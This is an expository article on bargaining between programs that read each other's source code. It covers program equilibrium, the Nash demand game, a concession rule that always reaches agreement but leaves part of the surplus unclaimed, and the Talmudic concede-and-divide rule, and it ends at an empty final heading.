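# Guaranteed Agreement and Lost Surplus in Bargaining Between Programs That Read Each Other's Code

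## How programs that read each other bargain, and how they can fail

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies agents who can all gain from a deal but prefer different deals. For example, a buyer and a seller may both profit from a sale at any price between 100 and 200 dollars, but each extra dollar on the price moves a dollar of gain from the buyer to the seller. In one special case, each agent acts through a computer program that can read the other program's source code before it acts. Economists and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that this transparency allows cooperation in games where it would otherwise fail. Transparency does much less to determine how the agents divide the gain. Later writers designed bargaining programs that always reach a deal, even when the two sides disagree about what is fair, but some of these designs do so by leaving part of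 the gain to neither side.

### Program games

A program game is built on an ordinary game, called the base game, in which each player picks an action and the actions together determine everyone's payoff. In the program game, players simultaneously submit programs instead. Each program reads the other programs' code and returns an action for its owner. These actions determine the payoffs as in the base game.

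*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the idea its standard form. It builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can open and compare. The paper defines a program equilibrium as a choice of programs, one for each player, such that no player can raise its expected payoff by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the strategies are programs.

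His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both would rather have both spaces open than both closed, but each does best by keeping their own closed while the other's is open. Suppose each gets 2 if both open their space and 1 if both refuse, while a lone refuser gets 3 and the programmer who opened gets 0. Refusing, usually called "defecting", is then better whatever the other does, because it gives 3 instead of 2 if the other opens and 1 instead of 0 if the other refuses. Two players who meet once and pick actions directly will both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 2 each if both opened.

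*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, traces the way out of mutual defection to the economist Preston McAfee, who in 1984 described a program that cooperates if the other player's code equals its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the opponent's program defects. The best possible payoff against a defector is 1, so neither player gains by switching. This argument doesn't require repeated play or goodwill.

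The test compares the programs' texts instead of predicting what the other program will do, which avoids the circularity that can arise when each side's promise depends on the other's action. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the problem with two shops that each advertise a price of 500 dollars and promise to undercut any competitor by 50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements, since each price would have to be 50 dollars below the other. A promise that depends on the other side's text avoids this problem because the text exists before either program runs. Papers in this literature usually also assume that every program halts against every other, so that the outcome is always well defined.

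McAfee's test compares the programs' texts literally, so two players who write it in different notations will defect against each other, even though their programs embody the same idea. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria of this type "very brittle" and study programs that run the opponent's program. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use programs that search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

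### Many equilibria and no way to choose

McAfee's trick can support outcomes other than cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An outcome is individually rational if it gives each player at least the lowest payoff that the others could force on it when it responds as well as it can. Tennenholtz proved that every individually rational outcome is the result of some program equilibrium, provided that players can reach it by choosing their actions or randomising over them independently.

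The construction generalises the disk-space case. All players submit the same text, which lists what each of them should do if all the texts match and, for each player, how the others will punish that player for submitting a different text. The punishment holds the player down to the minimum. Since everyone gets at least the minimum when the texts match, nobody gains by submitting a different one.

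In the disk-space game, the minimum is 1 for each player. Mutual cooperation at (2, 2) and mutual defection at (1, 1) both pass the test. So does a lopsided arrangement in which the second player always opens its disk and the first does so only half the time. This gives the first player 2.5 and the second 1, and a suitable pair of programs makes it as secure an equilibrium as mutual cooperation.

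Kalai and colleagues extended the result to outcomes that require the players to randomise together. Game theorists call a result of this kind a "folk theorem"; the best known says that players who meet repeatedly can sustain any individually rational payoffs. The extension can make outcomes much more efficient. In one of their games, one player must give way for the other to collect 10, and if both give way neither collects anything. If the players randomise independently and symmetrically, each gets at most 3⅛ on average, because they sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. With a joint lottery over who gives way, each gets 5 on average. The players can run this lottery without an outside referee. Each submits a number between 0 and 1 along with its commitment, and the fractional part of the sum decides the draw. If one player picks its number at random, the other cannot influence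 the result. Participation is voluntary, since each player can still play the original game without a commitment.

These theorems show that efficient outcomes are available as equilibria, usually a great many of them, but they don't single one out. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria "still require a high degree of coordination". They imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Any contract that benefits both is an equilibrium once both have signed it, but without talking the two are unlikely to choose the same one. Kalai and colleagues think it fairly likely that a conversation beforehand would solve the problem. That seems right when the parties mainly need to settle on the same contract. It is less reassuring when the seller wants the contract at 200 dollars and the buyer wants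 the one at 100, because each then has a reason to keep arguing for its own.

Programs can still fail to agree when they read each other's code. Suppose the seller's program sells only to a program that matches a text naming a price of $180, and the buyer's program requires a text naming $120. Both programs read each other perfectly and detect the mismatch, so there is no sale.

### Dividing a pie

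In the simplest version of the problem, two agents bargain over a pie of size 1. A deal gives a share x to the first agent and y to the second, with x + y no greater than 1. If they make no deal, they get the disagreement outcome, which here is nothing for either. A feasible outcome is efficient if no agent can gain unless another loses, and the set of efficient outcomes is called the Pareto frontier. Here, the frontier consists of the divisions that use up the whole pie, those with x + y = 1.

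Agents may also have views about which division is fair. An agent's claim is the share it considers fairly its own, written a for the first agent and b for the second. Each agent concedes the rest to the other, so the first concedes 1 − a and the second concedes 1 − b. If they agree about what is fair, each claims exactly what the other concedes, and a + b = 1.

In the early 1950s John Nash proposed studying bargaining by modeling the negotiation itself as a game with definite moves. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) presents this approach alongside the older method of listing properties that a good solution should have. In the Nash demand game, the best-known product of this approach, both players announce a demand at the same time and cannot take it back (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, 1989). Each player receives what it demanded if the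 demands are jointly feasible, and otherwise both get the disagreement outcome.

Suppose each agent demands the share of the pie it claims. Claims of 0.6 and 0.4 are compatible, so each agent gets what it demanded, but claims of 0.6 and 0.5 add up to more than the whole pie, so both agents get nothing. They get nothing whether their claims exceed the pie by 0.01 or by 0.5. Every efficient division is a Nash equilibrium of this game. If the other agent demands 0.7, the best reply is to demand 0.3, since asking for more yields nothing and asking for less yields less. Disagreement can also be an equilibrium, as when both agents demand the whole pie and neither can do better by changing its own demand alone.

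Nash proposed a way to choose among these many equilibria. He supposed that the players share a little uncertainty about the size of the pie, so demands that together nearly use it up carry some risk of exceeding it. As the uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria that have any chance of agreement converge on the division that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over disagreement. If both agents value the pie in proportion to its size, each gets half. This argument would settle the division between two agents who both accept it and have the same estimate of the risk, but it doesn't help an agent whose counterpart has already committed to demanding 0.6.

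That last possibility is serious only if players can really make such commitments. Binmore and colleagues point out that if one player could bind itself to hold out for a share of at least a, the other could do no better than hold out for 1 − a, whatever the value of a. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, they doubt that people can often bind themselves this way, since a threat that an offer is final is easy to dismiss as bluster. There is much less reason for doubt in a program game, because a player's program is its commitment and the opponent's program can read all of it.

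### The Scheduling Game

Two sensible players can fail to reach a deal even under full transparency. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) give the example of two principals who each have an AI assistant arrange a meeting between them. The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same one of three possible slots. The first number in each cell is the first principal's payoff.

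| | Second picks Slot 1 | Second picks Slot 2 | Second picks Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First picks Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **First picks Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First picks Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each principal likes its own slot best, and both would rather meet in Slot 3 than not meet. Slot 3 is still inefficient, because moving to Slot 1 would raise the first principal's payoff from 1 to 3 without lowering the second's.

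The second principal might submit either of two programs. The insisting program's code is "always Slot 2". The yielding program picks Slot 1 if the other side's code is exactly "always Slot 1", and otherwise picks Slot 2. The yielding program is attractive because it picks its owner's favourite slot against any opponent that might give way, and gives way to an opponent that plainly never will. The first principal may well think that the second has chosen it.

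The first principal's best reply to the yielding program is "always Slot 1", which earns 3. Suppose that it considers only these two programs for the second principal, and gives the yielding one probability q. "Always Slot 1" then earns 3 with probability q and nothing otherwise, so 3q on average. Against any other text, both of the second principal's programs pick Slot 2, so any alternative earns at most 1. "Always Slot 1" is therefore the better choice when q is above one third.

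The second principal can reason in the same way about the first. If each thinks the other has a 50% chance of yielding, each submits its insisting program and expects 1.5. The first assistant then picks Slot 1, the second picks Slot 2, and both principals get 0. The deal goes through only when one side insists and the other yields. Two yielding programs would also get 0, because neither would find an unconditional demand in the other's code and each would pick its own slot.

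Code-reading doesn't help here because the principals have to write their programs before either knows what the other has written. By the time the first assistant reads "always Slot 2", its own instructions are already final, and they don't depend on what it reads.

The pair of insisting programs is not a Nash equilibrium, which requires each program to be a best response to the program the other player actually submits. Since the second principal submitted "always Slot 2", the first would do better to submit a program that picks Slot 2 and collect 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead use subjective equilibrium, in which each player's program maximises expected payoff under that player's own probability distribution over the programs its counterpart might submit. This distribution need not be accurate, and in the Scheduling Game both principals choose well given their beliefs but are wrong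 about each other.

Subjective equilibrium is weaker than Nash equilibrium, which assumes that each player has predicted the other's program correctly. For two parties who have never dealt with each other, that assumption removes most of the problem. Subjective equilibrium can justify almost any behaviour if the players' beliefs are odd enough, but a belief that gives one chance in three, as in this example, is neither odd nor overconfident.

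### Losing part of the pie

Agents dividing a pie can reach a deal that leaves part of it to nobody, whereas a meeting either happens or doesn't. The part nobody gets is the wasted surplus, which can arise in two ways.

Suppose that each agent claims 0.6. The claims add up to 1.2, so they overlap by 0.2, and under the rules of the demand game both agents get nothing. Binmore and colleagues describe a gentler model, which John Harsanyi built on earlier work by Frederik Zeuthen. In this model, incompatible demands lead to a second stage, where each agent decides whether to concede or hold out. If both hold out, they get nothing. If both concede, each receives only what the other offered it, which here is 0.4, and the contested 0.2 is discarded. Harsanyi's agents have no particular reason to both concede, since an agent that expects the other to concede does better by holding out for 0.6. Still,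 a deal that discards only the contested part preserves four fifths of the surplus, all of which would be lost in the demand game.

Suppose instead that each agent claims only 0.4. The demands are compatible, so each agent receives 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 is left undistributed because neither claimed it. Mutual concession also leaves each agent with 0.4, but there the leftover 0.2 is contested, so any division of it gives at least one agent something that the other claims. Splitting an unclaimed 0.2 gives both agents more than they asked for and takes nothing that either regards as its own.

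## A rule that always reaches agreement by giving each agent what the other concedes

In Harsanyi's model, two agents who each claim 0.6 of a pie get 0.4 each only if both decide to concede, and neither has much reason to. Programs can concede automatically. Stuart Armstrong described a rule for this in a comment on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a forum post presenting an idea from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop.

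Yudkowsky asked how an agent should bargain with a counterpart that reads its code and sincerely disagrees about what is fair. If the agent accepts any efficient deal, the counterpart can exploit it by offering only the deal that suits the counterpart best. An agent that accepts only deals it considers fair gets no deal with anyone who disagrees. Yudkowsky suggested that there are acceptable deals in between, in which both sides do worse than they would at the fair outcome. Armstrong replied with a specific way to pick one.

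### The rule

Each agent names an efficient outcome that it considers fair, including a payoff for both agents. Each agent then receives the payoff that the other's outcome assigns to it. If the first agent names A = (A₁, A₂) and the second names B = (B₁, B₂), the deal is (B₁, A₂). We can call this the concession rule, since each agent gets what the other concedes.

An agent cannot raise its own payoff under this rule by naming an outcome more favourable to itself. In Armstrong's words, "you're not determining your own outcome, but only that of the other player". (It cannot lower its payoff that way either, so it has no positive reason to be honest.)

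Yudkowsky's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played for four rounds. In each round the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Cooperating throughout gives (12, 12). If the players make no deal, they defect throughout and get (8, 8). Suppose the first player thinks (12, 12) is fair and the second thinks (11, 13) is. The second player concedes 11 to the first, and the first concedes 12 to the second, so the concession rule gives (11, 12). Each player gets 1 point less than it considers fair, but the first gets 3 points more than with no deal and the second gets 4 more.

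These figures are only illustrative, because (11, 13) is slightly beyond what the game allows. The second player can get more than 12 only if it sometimes defects while the first cooperates, and in each such round the first player loses 3 points while the second gains only 2. When the first player gets 11, the second can therefore get at most about 12.67. If the second player names (11, 12.67) instead, the deal stays the same, because the rule doesn't use the payoff a player names for itself.

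To reach (11, 12), the programs need a joint lottery. They could both cooperate in every round with probability 85%, both defect in every round with probability 10%, and, with probability 5%, have the first cooperate in every round while the second defects. The first player's average is then 10.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 11, and the second's is 10.2 + 0.8 + 1 = 12. The 10% chance of mutual defection is wasteful, because cooperating in those cases too would raise the averages to (11.4, 12.4), which is efficient.

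### Why the deal is always feasible

On a graph with the first agent's payoff on the horizontal axis and the second agent's on the vertical axis, the Pareto frontier slopes down to the right. If the claims overlap, the first agent's fair outcome A lies below and to the right of the second agent's fair outcome B. The concession rule picks the point directly left of A and directly below B.

Armstrong described this corner as the best of the points that are worse than both fair outcomes. In any outcome that is no better for either agent than A, and no better for either than B, the first agent gets at most B₁, the smaller of the two payoffs named for it, and the second gets at most A₂. The corner gives both agents these maximums at once. Armstrong concluded that no other method can do better as long as neither agent may receive more than the other considers its fair share. The conclusion is correct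 but depends heavily on that condition, which an agent that cares only about its own payoff has no obvious reason to insist on.

The proof that the agents can reach the corner relies on free disposal, the assumption that agents can always throw away some of their gains. Formally, if an outcome is feasible, so is every outcome that gives each agent no more than that outcome does and no less than disagreement would. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists free disposal among the standard assumptions of bargaining theory.

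Suppose that A and B are both feasible, that both give each agent at least its disagreement payoff, and that the claims overlap, so A₁ is greater than B₁. The deal (B₁, A₂) gives the second agent the same payoff as A and the first agent less, so it is feasible by free disposal. It also gives each agent at least its disagreement payoff, because A and B both do.

The agents can start from the deal the first agent considers fair and discard all of the first agent's payoff except what the second agent concedes. They could equally start from B and discard part of the second agent's payoff. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the frontier.

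Agents who share a pie can discard part of it, but part of a meeting is harder to discard. In the Scheduling Game of DiGiovanni and colleagues, the first principal would name Slot 1, with payoffs (3, 1), and the second would name Slot 2, with payoffs (1, 3). The concession rule gives (1, 1), which is what Slot 3 offers. If Slot 3 did not exist, the assistants could get the same average payoffs by cancelling the meeting half the time and otherwise tossing a coin between the other two slots. Free disposal is therefore a mild assumption for programs that can randomise together, though principals may dislike the cancellation of a meeting that everyone wanted.

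### How much the rule wastes

On a pie of size 1, with claims a and b, the concession rule gives the first agent 1 − b and the second 1 − a. Together they receive 2 − a − b, so the wasted surplus is

1 − (2 − a − b) = a + b − 1.

The wasted surplus is a + b − 1, the amount by which the claims overlap. Claims of 0.6 and 0.6 give (0.4, 0.4) and waste 0.2, and claims of 0.6 and 0.5 give (0.5, 0.4) and waste 0.1. Each agent also falls short of its claim by the full overlap. The first, for example, claims a and gets 1 − b, a shortfall of a + b − 1.

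Unlike in the Nash demand game, the loss grows in proportion to the disagreement, so if the claims overlap by 0.01, the agents lose only 0.01. If both agents claim the whole pie, they concede nothing, so both get nothing. The rule still produces a deal in this case, but the deal is worth no more than disagreement, because its value comes entirely from what the agents concede.

The loss can also fall very unevenly. If the first agent claims everything and the second claims half, the first receives 0.5 and the second receives nothing. The first agent would have received the same 0.5 with a moderate claim, so claiming everything only reduces the second agent's share.

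The formula adds the two agents' shares, which makes sense for a pie or a sum of money. It makes less sense for payoffs that measure how strongly each agent prefers one outcome to another, because those payoffs have no common unit. A commenter raised this objection to Yudkowsky's post, and Yudkowsky agreed that there is no canonical way to split such payoffs evenly. The concession rule does not need a common unit. Doubling all of the first agent's payoffs doubles A₁, B₁ and that agent's part of the deal, so the physical arrangement stays the same.

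### A clash between two principled solutions

Agents can disagree about fairness without greed or bad faith, because bargaining theory has several well-supported definitions of a fair deal, and they sometimes give different answers. Nash's argument about demands singled out one of these, the Nash solution, which is the deal with the largest product of the agents' gains. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another in 1975. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution finds the most each agent could gain from any deal that is at least as good for the other as disagreement, then gives both agents the same fraction of their maximum gains, with that fraction as large as possible.

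For example, two agents share two hours on a computer. The first has enough work to fill both hours, but the second has only one hour's work. If payoffs are hours of useful work, the feasible set is the region with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the agents get (0, 0) if they don't reach a deal.

The Nash solution is (1, 1), or an hour each. The product of the gains there is 1, and it falls if the first agent gets more time at the second's expense. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of the most they could get, which is 2 hours for the first and 1 for the second. The largest fraction that both can have at once is two thirds, which gives (4/3, 2/3). The first agent then gets 80 minutes and the second gets 40, so the first does better than under the Nash solution at the second's expense.

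Each agent can defend the solution it prefers. The second agent can argue that if it also had two hours' work, the situation would be symmetric and an equal split would clearly be fair. Having less work only rules out deals that give it more than an hour. The equal split is still available, so the second agent can say there is no reason to abandon it. This argument relies on what Kıbrıs calls contraction independence, the principle that agents should keep an agreed deal if the set of possible deals shrinks but still includes it.

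The first agent can reply with a different comparison. Suppose the only possible deals lay in the smaller region with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (4/3, 2/3) and (0, 1). If the agents measured the first agent's payoff in units of two hours, this region would be symmetric, and the fair deal in it would be (4/3, 2/3). The real situation adds some deals without changing the most that either agent could get. Under a principle called individual monotonicity, such additions shouldn't make either agent worse off. Since (4/3, 2/3) is still efficient, any other deal would leave one agent with less than before.

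Nash proved that his solution is the only one that satisfies contraction independence together with efficiency, equal treatment of agents in symmetric problems, and independence from the units of payoff. Kalai and Smorodinsky proved the same of theirs with individual monotonicity in place of contraction independence, so two agents who accept the other three conditions can still disagree about which solution to use.

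If each agent names the solution that favours it, the first names (4/3, 2/3) and the second names (1, 1). The concession rule then gives (1, 2/3). The first agent gets 60 minutes, the second gets 40, and the computer is idle for 20. Either agent could use the idle time without making the other worse off.

Kıbrıs uses another example in which the same conflict causes a much smaller loss. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff t that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union, and the candidate joins only if they agree. The Union wants a low tariff and has payoff 1 − t, while the candidate wants a high one and has payoff √t. Both get 0 if the talks fail. The Union would favour the Nash solution, which sets the tariff at one third, and the candidate would favour the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which sets it at about 0.38. The payoffs to the Union and the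 candidate are about (0.667, 0.577) under the Nash solution and (0.618, 0.618) under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

Under the concession rule, the Union would get 0.618 and the candidate 0.577. No tariff gives exactly these payoffs if accession is certain, but they can be reached with a tariff of about 0.36 and a 3.6% chance that the talks collapse. The two sides would accept this small risk of losing the whole agreement because they cannot settle a difference of about five percentage points. This looks unreasonable, though human negotiators have taken larger risks over smaller differences.

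*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) treats clashes of this kind as a practical problem for AI systems that bargain on people's behalf. It locates the difficulty in asymmetric bargaining problems and argues that agents whose developers train them separately may follow incompatible norms. The computer-time example fits that description. In a symmetric problem, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions coincide, so the agents have no reason to disagree over which to use. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* adds that these classic solutions help only if the agents coordinate on one notion of a fair deal, which even advanced AI systems might fail to do.

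### Earlier answers from economics

Yudkowsky asked his readers whether his idea already existed in the literature. Economists had at least studied the problem. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit Eric van Damme with the first model, in 1986, of agents who bring different solutions to the same bargaining problem. They call this a meta-bargaining problem and propose a mechanism called Unanimous-Concession. The same three economists had already proposed a compromise procedure for two agents with different notions of a just outcome in *A Mechanism For Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Peris Ferrando, Subiza and Marco, 1995).

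In van Damme's game, as Kıbrıs describes it, each agent declares a solution, such as Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky. If the two solutions give different answers, the agents rule out every deal that gives either agent more than its own solution does. They then apply both solutions to the remaining deals, and repeat this if the answers still differ.

In the computer-time example, the first agent declares Kalai-Smorodinsky and asks for 80 minutes, while the second declares Nash and asks for 60. The next step rules out deals that give the first agent more than 80 minutes. This lowers the most the first agent could get, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives it only about 69 minutes, while the Nash solution still gives each agent 60. In the following round, the first agent's request drops to 64 minutes, and it keeps falling towards 60. The process ends with 60 minutes for each agent and no idle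 time.

The first agent has gained nothing by declaring Kalai-Smorodinsky. Van Damme showed that for a large class of solutions, the only Nash equilibrium of this game is for both agents to declare the Nash solution. His procedure wastes no surplus, but it settles the argument in favour of the Nash solution. An agent that sincerely believes in Kalai-Smorodinsky could reasonably refuse to take part, and the agents would then have to argue about procedures instead of deals.

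Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, also use repetition to reach the frontier when players propose different solutions. At each stage, their procedure improves the disagreement outcome from which the players bargain. The concession rule stops after one step and leaves the remaining surplus unallocated, for incentive reasons.

### When both agents are generous

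The claims so far have overlapped, but agents can also claim too little. If each claims 0.4 of the pie, each concedes 0.6 to the other, and the rule would give them 1.2 pies in total. The feasibility proof fails here because it relies on the first agent claiming more than the second concedes to it. The corner then lies beyond the frontier, so the agents cannot reach it by discarding part of A or B.

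One participant in the 2013 discussion described overlapping claims as "the only interesting case", but a program also has to handle the case where both agents are generous. If each concedes 0.6 of the pie, two programs that follow the formula literally would each try to take 0.6. Both would then get nothing if the underlying game is the Nash demand game.

Armstrong's geometric description avoids this failure, although he presented it as another way of seeing the same rule. With claims of 0.4 and 0.4, the first agent names (0.4, 0.6) and the second names (0.6, 0.4). The best point that gives neither agent more than either of these points does is (0.4, 0.4). The formula gives each agent what the other concedes, while the geometric description gives it the smaller of that concession and its own claim. The formula and the description give the same result whenever the claims overlap, but differ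 whenever the agents are generous.

Under the geometric version, generous agents receive only their claims, as in the Nash demand game, and lose the unclaimed 0.2. This is simple and always feasible, and it needs no further agreement between the programs. But it penalises modest claims, because an agent that claims 0.4 when the other concedes 0.6 could have had 0.6 by asking for it, without reducing the other's share.

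The alternative is to pick an efficient division that both agents accept. If the claims are 0.4 and 0.4, any division that gives the first agent between 0.4 and 0.6 and the rest to the second gives each at least its claim. The programs still need a way to choose within this range. One obvious choice is the midpoint, which gives each agent half here. For claims a and b, the midpoint gives the first agent (1 + a − b)/2, so an agent that raises its claim by 0.1 gains 0.05, as long as the claims still sum to no more than 1.

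The programs could instead choose a default division, such as an equal split, whenever it falls within the range, and otherwise choose the acceptable division closest to it. With claims of 0.3 and 0.5, the first agent may receive anything from 0.3 to 0.5, so both get half. With claims of 0.2 and 0.6, the first agent may receive at most 0.4, so the division is (0.4, 0.6). An agent that claims less than half gains nothing by claiming slightly more, as long as the equal split stays within the range.

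Any such method works only if both programs contain it. If one program used the midpoint and the other used an equal split, they could fail to coordinate, as in the Scheduling Game. A mismatch does less harm here, though, because programs that find different methods in each other's code can fall back on awarding only the claims. Making an efficient choice with that fallback seems clearly better than always awarding only the claims.

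### What the loss buys

For a rule that wastes part of the surplus, what the agents would get by insisting on their claims is a more relevant comparison than an efficient deal. In a small example, half of a population claims 0.5, the other half claims 0.6, and the agents meet in random pairs. The table compares the concession rule with firm demands, which follow the rules of the Nash demand game.

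| Claims | Share of pairs | Pie realised with firm demands | Pie realised with the concession rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 25% | 0% | 80% |
| **Average** | | **25%** | **90%** |

Firm demands lead to agreement only when two moderate agents meet. The concession rule loses nothing in that case, a tenth of the pie when a moderate agent meets one that claims 0.6, and a fifth when both claim 0.6, so its average loss is a tenth.

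The concession rule's advantage doesn't depend on an even split of the population. If a proportion p claims 0.6 and the rest claim 0.5, firm demands realise (1 − p)² of the pie on average and the concession rule realises 1 − 0.2p. With p at 10%, firm demands realise 81% and the concession rule 98%. With p at 100%, the figures are 0% and 80%. If claims vary continuously between 0.5 and 0.7, with an average of 0.6, firm demands almost never succeed, because almost every pair's claims add up to more than the pie. The concession rule still realises 80%, since its average loss depends only on the average claim when no pair's claims add up to less than the pie.

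Generous agents narrow the gap. Suppose a third of the population claims 0.4 of the pie, a third 0.5 and a third 0.6. Firm demands then realise about 62% of the pie on average. The concession rule realises about 91% if pairs whose claims total less than the pie receive only those claims, and about 96% if those pairs divide the whole pie.

These figures treat the claims as fixed, which favours the concession rule. In the original population, an agent that claims 0.6 under firm demands never gets anything. It would average 0.25 if it claimed 0.5, and it would get 0.4 every time if it claimed 0.4. Firm demands therefore give agents a strong incentive to moderate their claims, and if everyone came to claim 0.5, they would realise the whole pie. Under the concession rule, agents who claim 0.5 and agents who claim 0.6 both average 0.45, so the rule creates no such incentive. The difference between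 25% and 90% is a fair measure of what the rule saves when agents honestly disagree and won't change their minds, but it is a much less reliable measure when agents choose their claims strategically.

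## Why the lost surplus cannot simply be shared out

Two agents who each claim 0.6 of a pie get 0.4 each under the concession rule, and nobody gets the remaining 0.2. Both would be better off splitting it equally, which would give each of them half the pie. But if agents always split the contested part, a larger claim brings a larger share, so each agent has a reason to claim more than it thinks is fair.

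### A proof for the pie

Every efficient rule for dividing a pie has this problem, unless it ignores the claims altogether. Suppose a rule takes the claims a and b and gives the first agent a share x and the second a share y. Each agent wants as much pie as possible, whatever it thinks is fair. If reporting 0.5 and reporting 0.6 gave the first agent different shares, an agent that honestly believed in the claim with the smaller share would gain by reporting the other. So if no agent can ever gain from a false report, the first agent's share can depend only on the second agent's claim, and we can write it as x(b). By the same reasoning, the second agent's share is y(a).

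If the rule also wastes nothing, then

x(b) + y(a) = 1 for all a and b.

If we hold b at 0.5 and let a vary, the equation gives y(a) = 1 − x(0.5). The right-hand side doesn't contain a, so the second agent gets the same share whatever the first agent claims. The first agent gets the rest, so its share is constant too. An efficient rule that doesn't reward false reports must therefore divide the pie the same way whatever the agents think is fair.

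Using lotteries doesn't avoid this result, because the proof still works if x and y are average shares. Applying the rule only when the claims overlap doesn't avoid it either, because a claim to the whole pie overlaps with any claim the other agent might make. We can therefore run the same argument with one claim fixed at 1.

The concession rule avoids this result only by wasting surplus, and a fixed division is sometimes better. If both agents claim at least half, each concedes at most half to the other, so neither gets more than half. An equal split would be at least as good for both. An agent gets more than half under the concession rule only if the other claims less than half. With claims of 0.7 and 0.4, for example, the agents get 0.6 and 0.3. Two agents who would both accept half should therefore split the surplus equally without making claims. But an agent that thinks it deserves 0.6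 may not accept half, and no third party can make it.

### Splitting the contested part equally

A rule about two thousand years old, often called concede-and-divide, does share out the contested part. In a case from the Mishna, a part of the Talmud, two people hold a garment. The first claims all of it and receives three quarters, and the second claims half and receives one quarter. As Aumann and Maschler explain in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (1985), the second person concedes half the garment to the first, so only the other half is in dispute, and they divide that half equally.

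On a pie of size 1, the second agent concedes 1 − b to the first, and the contested part is a + b − 1. The first agent therefore gets

(1 − b) + (a + b − 1)/2 = (1 + a − b)/2.

Each agent gets what it would get under the concession rule plus half the surplus lost under that rule. If both agents claim 0.6, each gets 0.5, and if they claim 0.6 and 0.5, they get 0.55 and 0.45.

Aumann and Maschler extended the principle to any number of claimants and used it to explain a passage in the Talmud that had puzzled commentators for centuries. A man dies owing 100, 200 and 300 to three creditors. If he leaves an estate of 200, the creditors receive 50, 75 and 75. Any two of them divide their joint award by concede-and-divide. For example, the first two receive 125 between them. The first, who is owed 100, concedes 25. The second, who is owed more than 125, concedes nothing. They split the contested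 100 equally, which gives them 50 and 75. Aumann and Maschler proved that every bankruptcy problem has exactly one division in which every pair of claimants splits its joint award this way.

The rule suits a bankruptcy court because the debts are valid and a creditor can't increase what it is owed by asking for more. In a program game, a claim is only a number that a player writes into its program. Under concede-and-divide, an agent that raises its claim by 0.1 gets 0.05 more, whatever the other agent claims. Its best claim is always the whole pie. (Dividing the pie in proportion to the claims, as modern law often does with debts, also rewards larger claims.)

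If both agents claim the whole pie, each gets half and nothing is wasted. Both do better than under the concession rule when each claims 0.6. But their views about fairness no longer affect the split. Even if both sincerely think the first agent deserves 0.6, each does best by claiming the whole pie, so they split it equally.

An honest agent also does badly against a strategic one. If the honest agent claims half because it thinks half is fair, and the strategic agent claims everything because that maximizes its share, the honest agent gets a quarter and the strategic agent gets three quarters, as in the garment case. Under the concession rule, the honest agent would get nothing, but the strategic agent would have no selfish reason to claim everything.

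An agent that wants more than half can still argue about the rule. Suppose the rule gives the first agent a fraction w of the contested part and the second agent the rest. The first agent then gains w for each unit it adds to its claim, and the second gains 1 − w. If both claim everything, they get w and 1 − w. If the first agent thinks it deserves 0.6, it will therefore want w to be 0.6, and the original disagreement becomes a disagreement about w. Setting w to 0 removes the first agent's incentive to exaggerate, but only by letting the second agent take whatever it claims.

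### Letting a coin decide

The agents could instead each propose a division and toss a coin to decide which proposal to use, a procedure economists call random dictatorship. The first agent gets a if it wins the toss and 1 − b if it loses, so its average share is (1 + a − b)/2, the same as under concede-and-divide. Each agent again does best by proposing to keep everything. Each then has an even chance of getting the whole pie or nothing, an average of half the pie.

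The coin toss wastes no surplus if each agent's payoff is simply its share of the pie, but it can waste some if the agents dislike risk. Kıbrıs describes a version of the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country in which the Union's payoff from a tariff t is √(1 − t) and the candidate's is √t. The two payoffs satisfy x² + y² = 1, so the frontier is a quarter circle. A selfish Union would propose a tariff of 0 and a selfish candidate a tariff of 1. If a coin toss decides between these proposals, each side has an equal chance of getting 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. A guaranteed tariff of 0.5 would give each side about 0.71.

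The loss is small if the proposals are moderate. Suppose the Union proposes a tariff of 0.36, with payoffs of (0.8, 0.6), and the candidate proposes 0.64, with payoffs of (0.6, 0.8). The coin toss gives each side 0.7 on average, only slightly less than the best equal deal. The concession rule would give each side 0.6. A coin toss is therefore an attractive way for sincere agents to settle a modest disagreement, even when the frontier is curved, but it gives self-interested agents no reason to keep their proposals moderate.

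### Agreeing on a solution in advance

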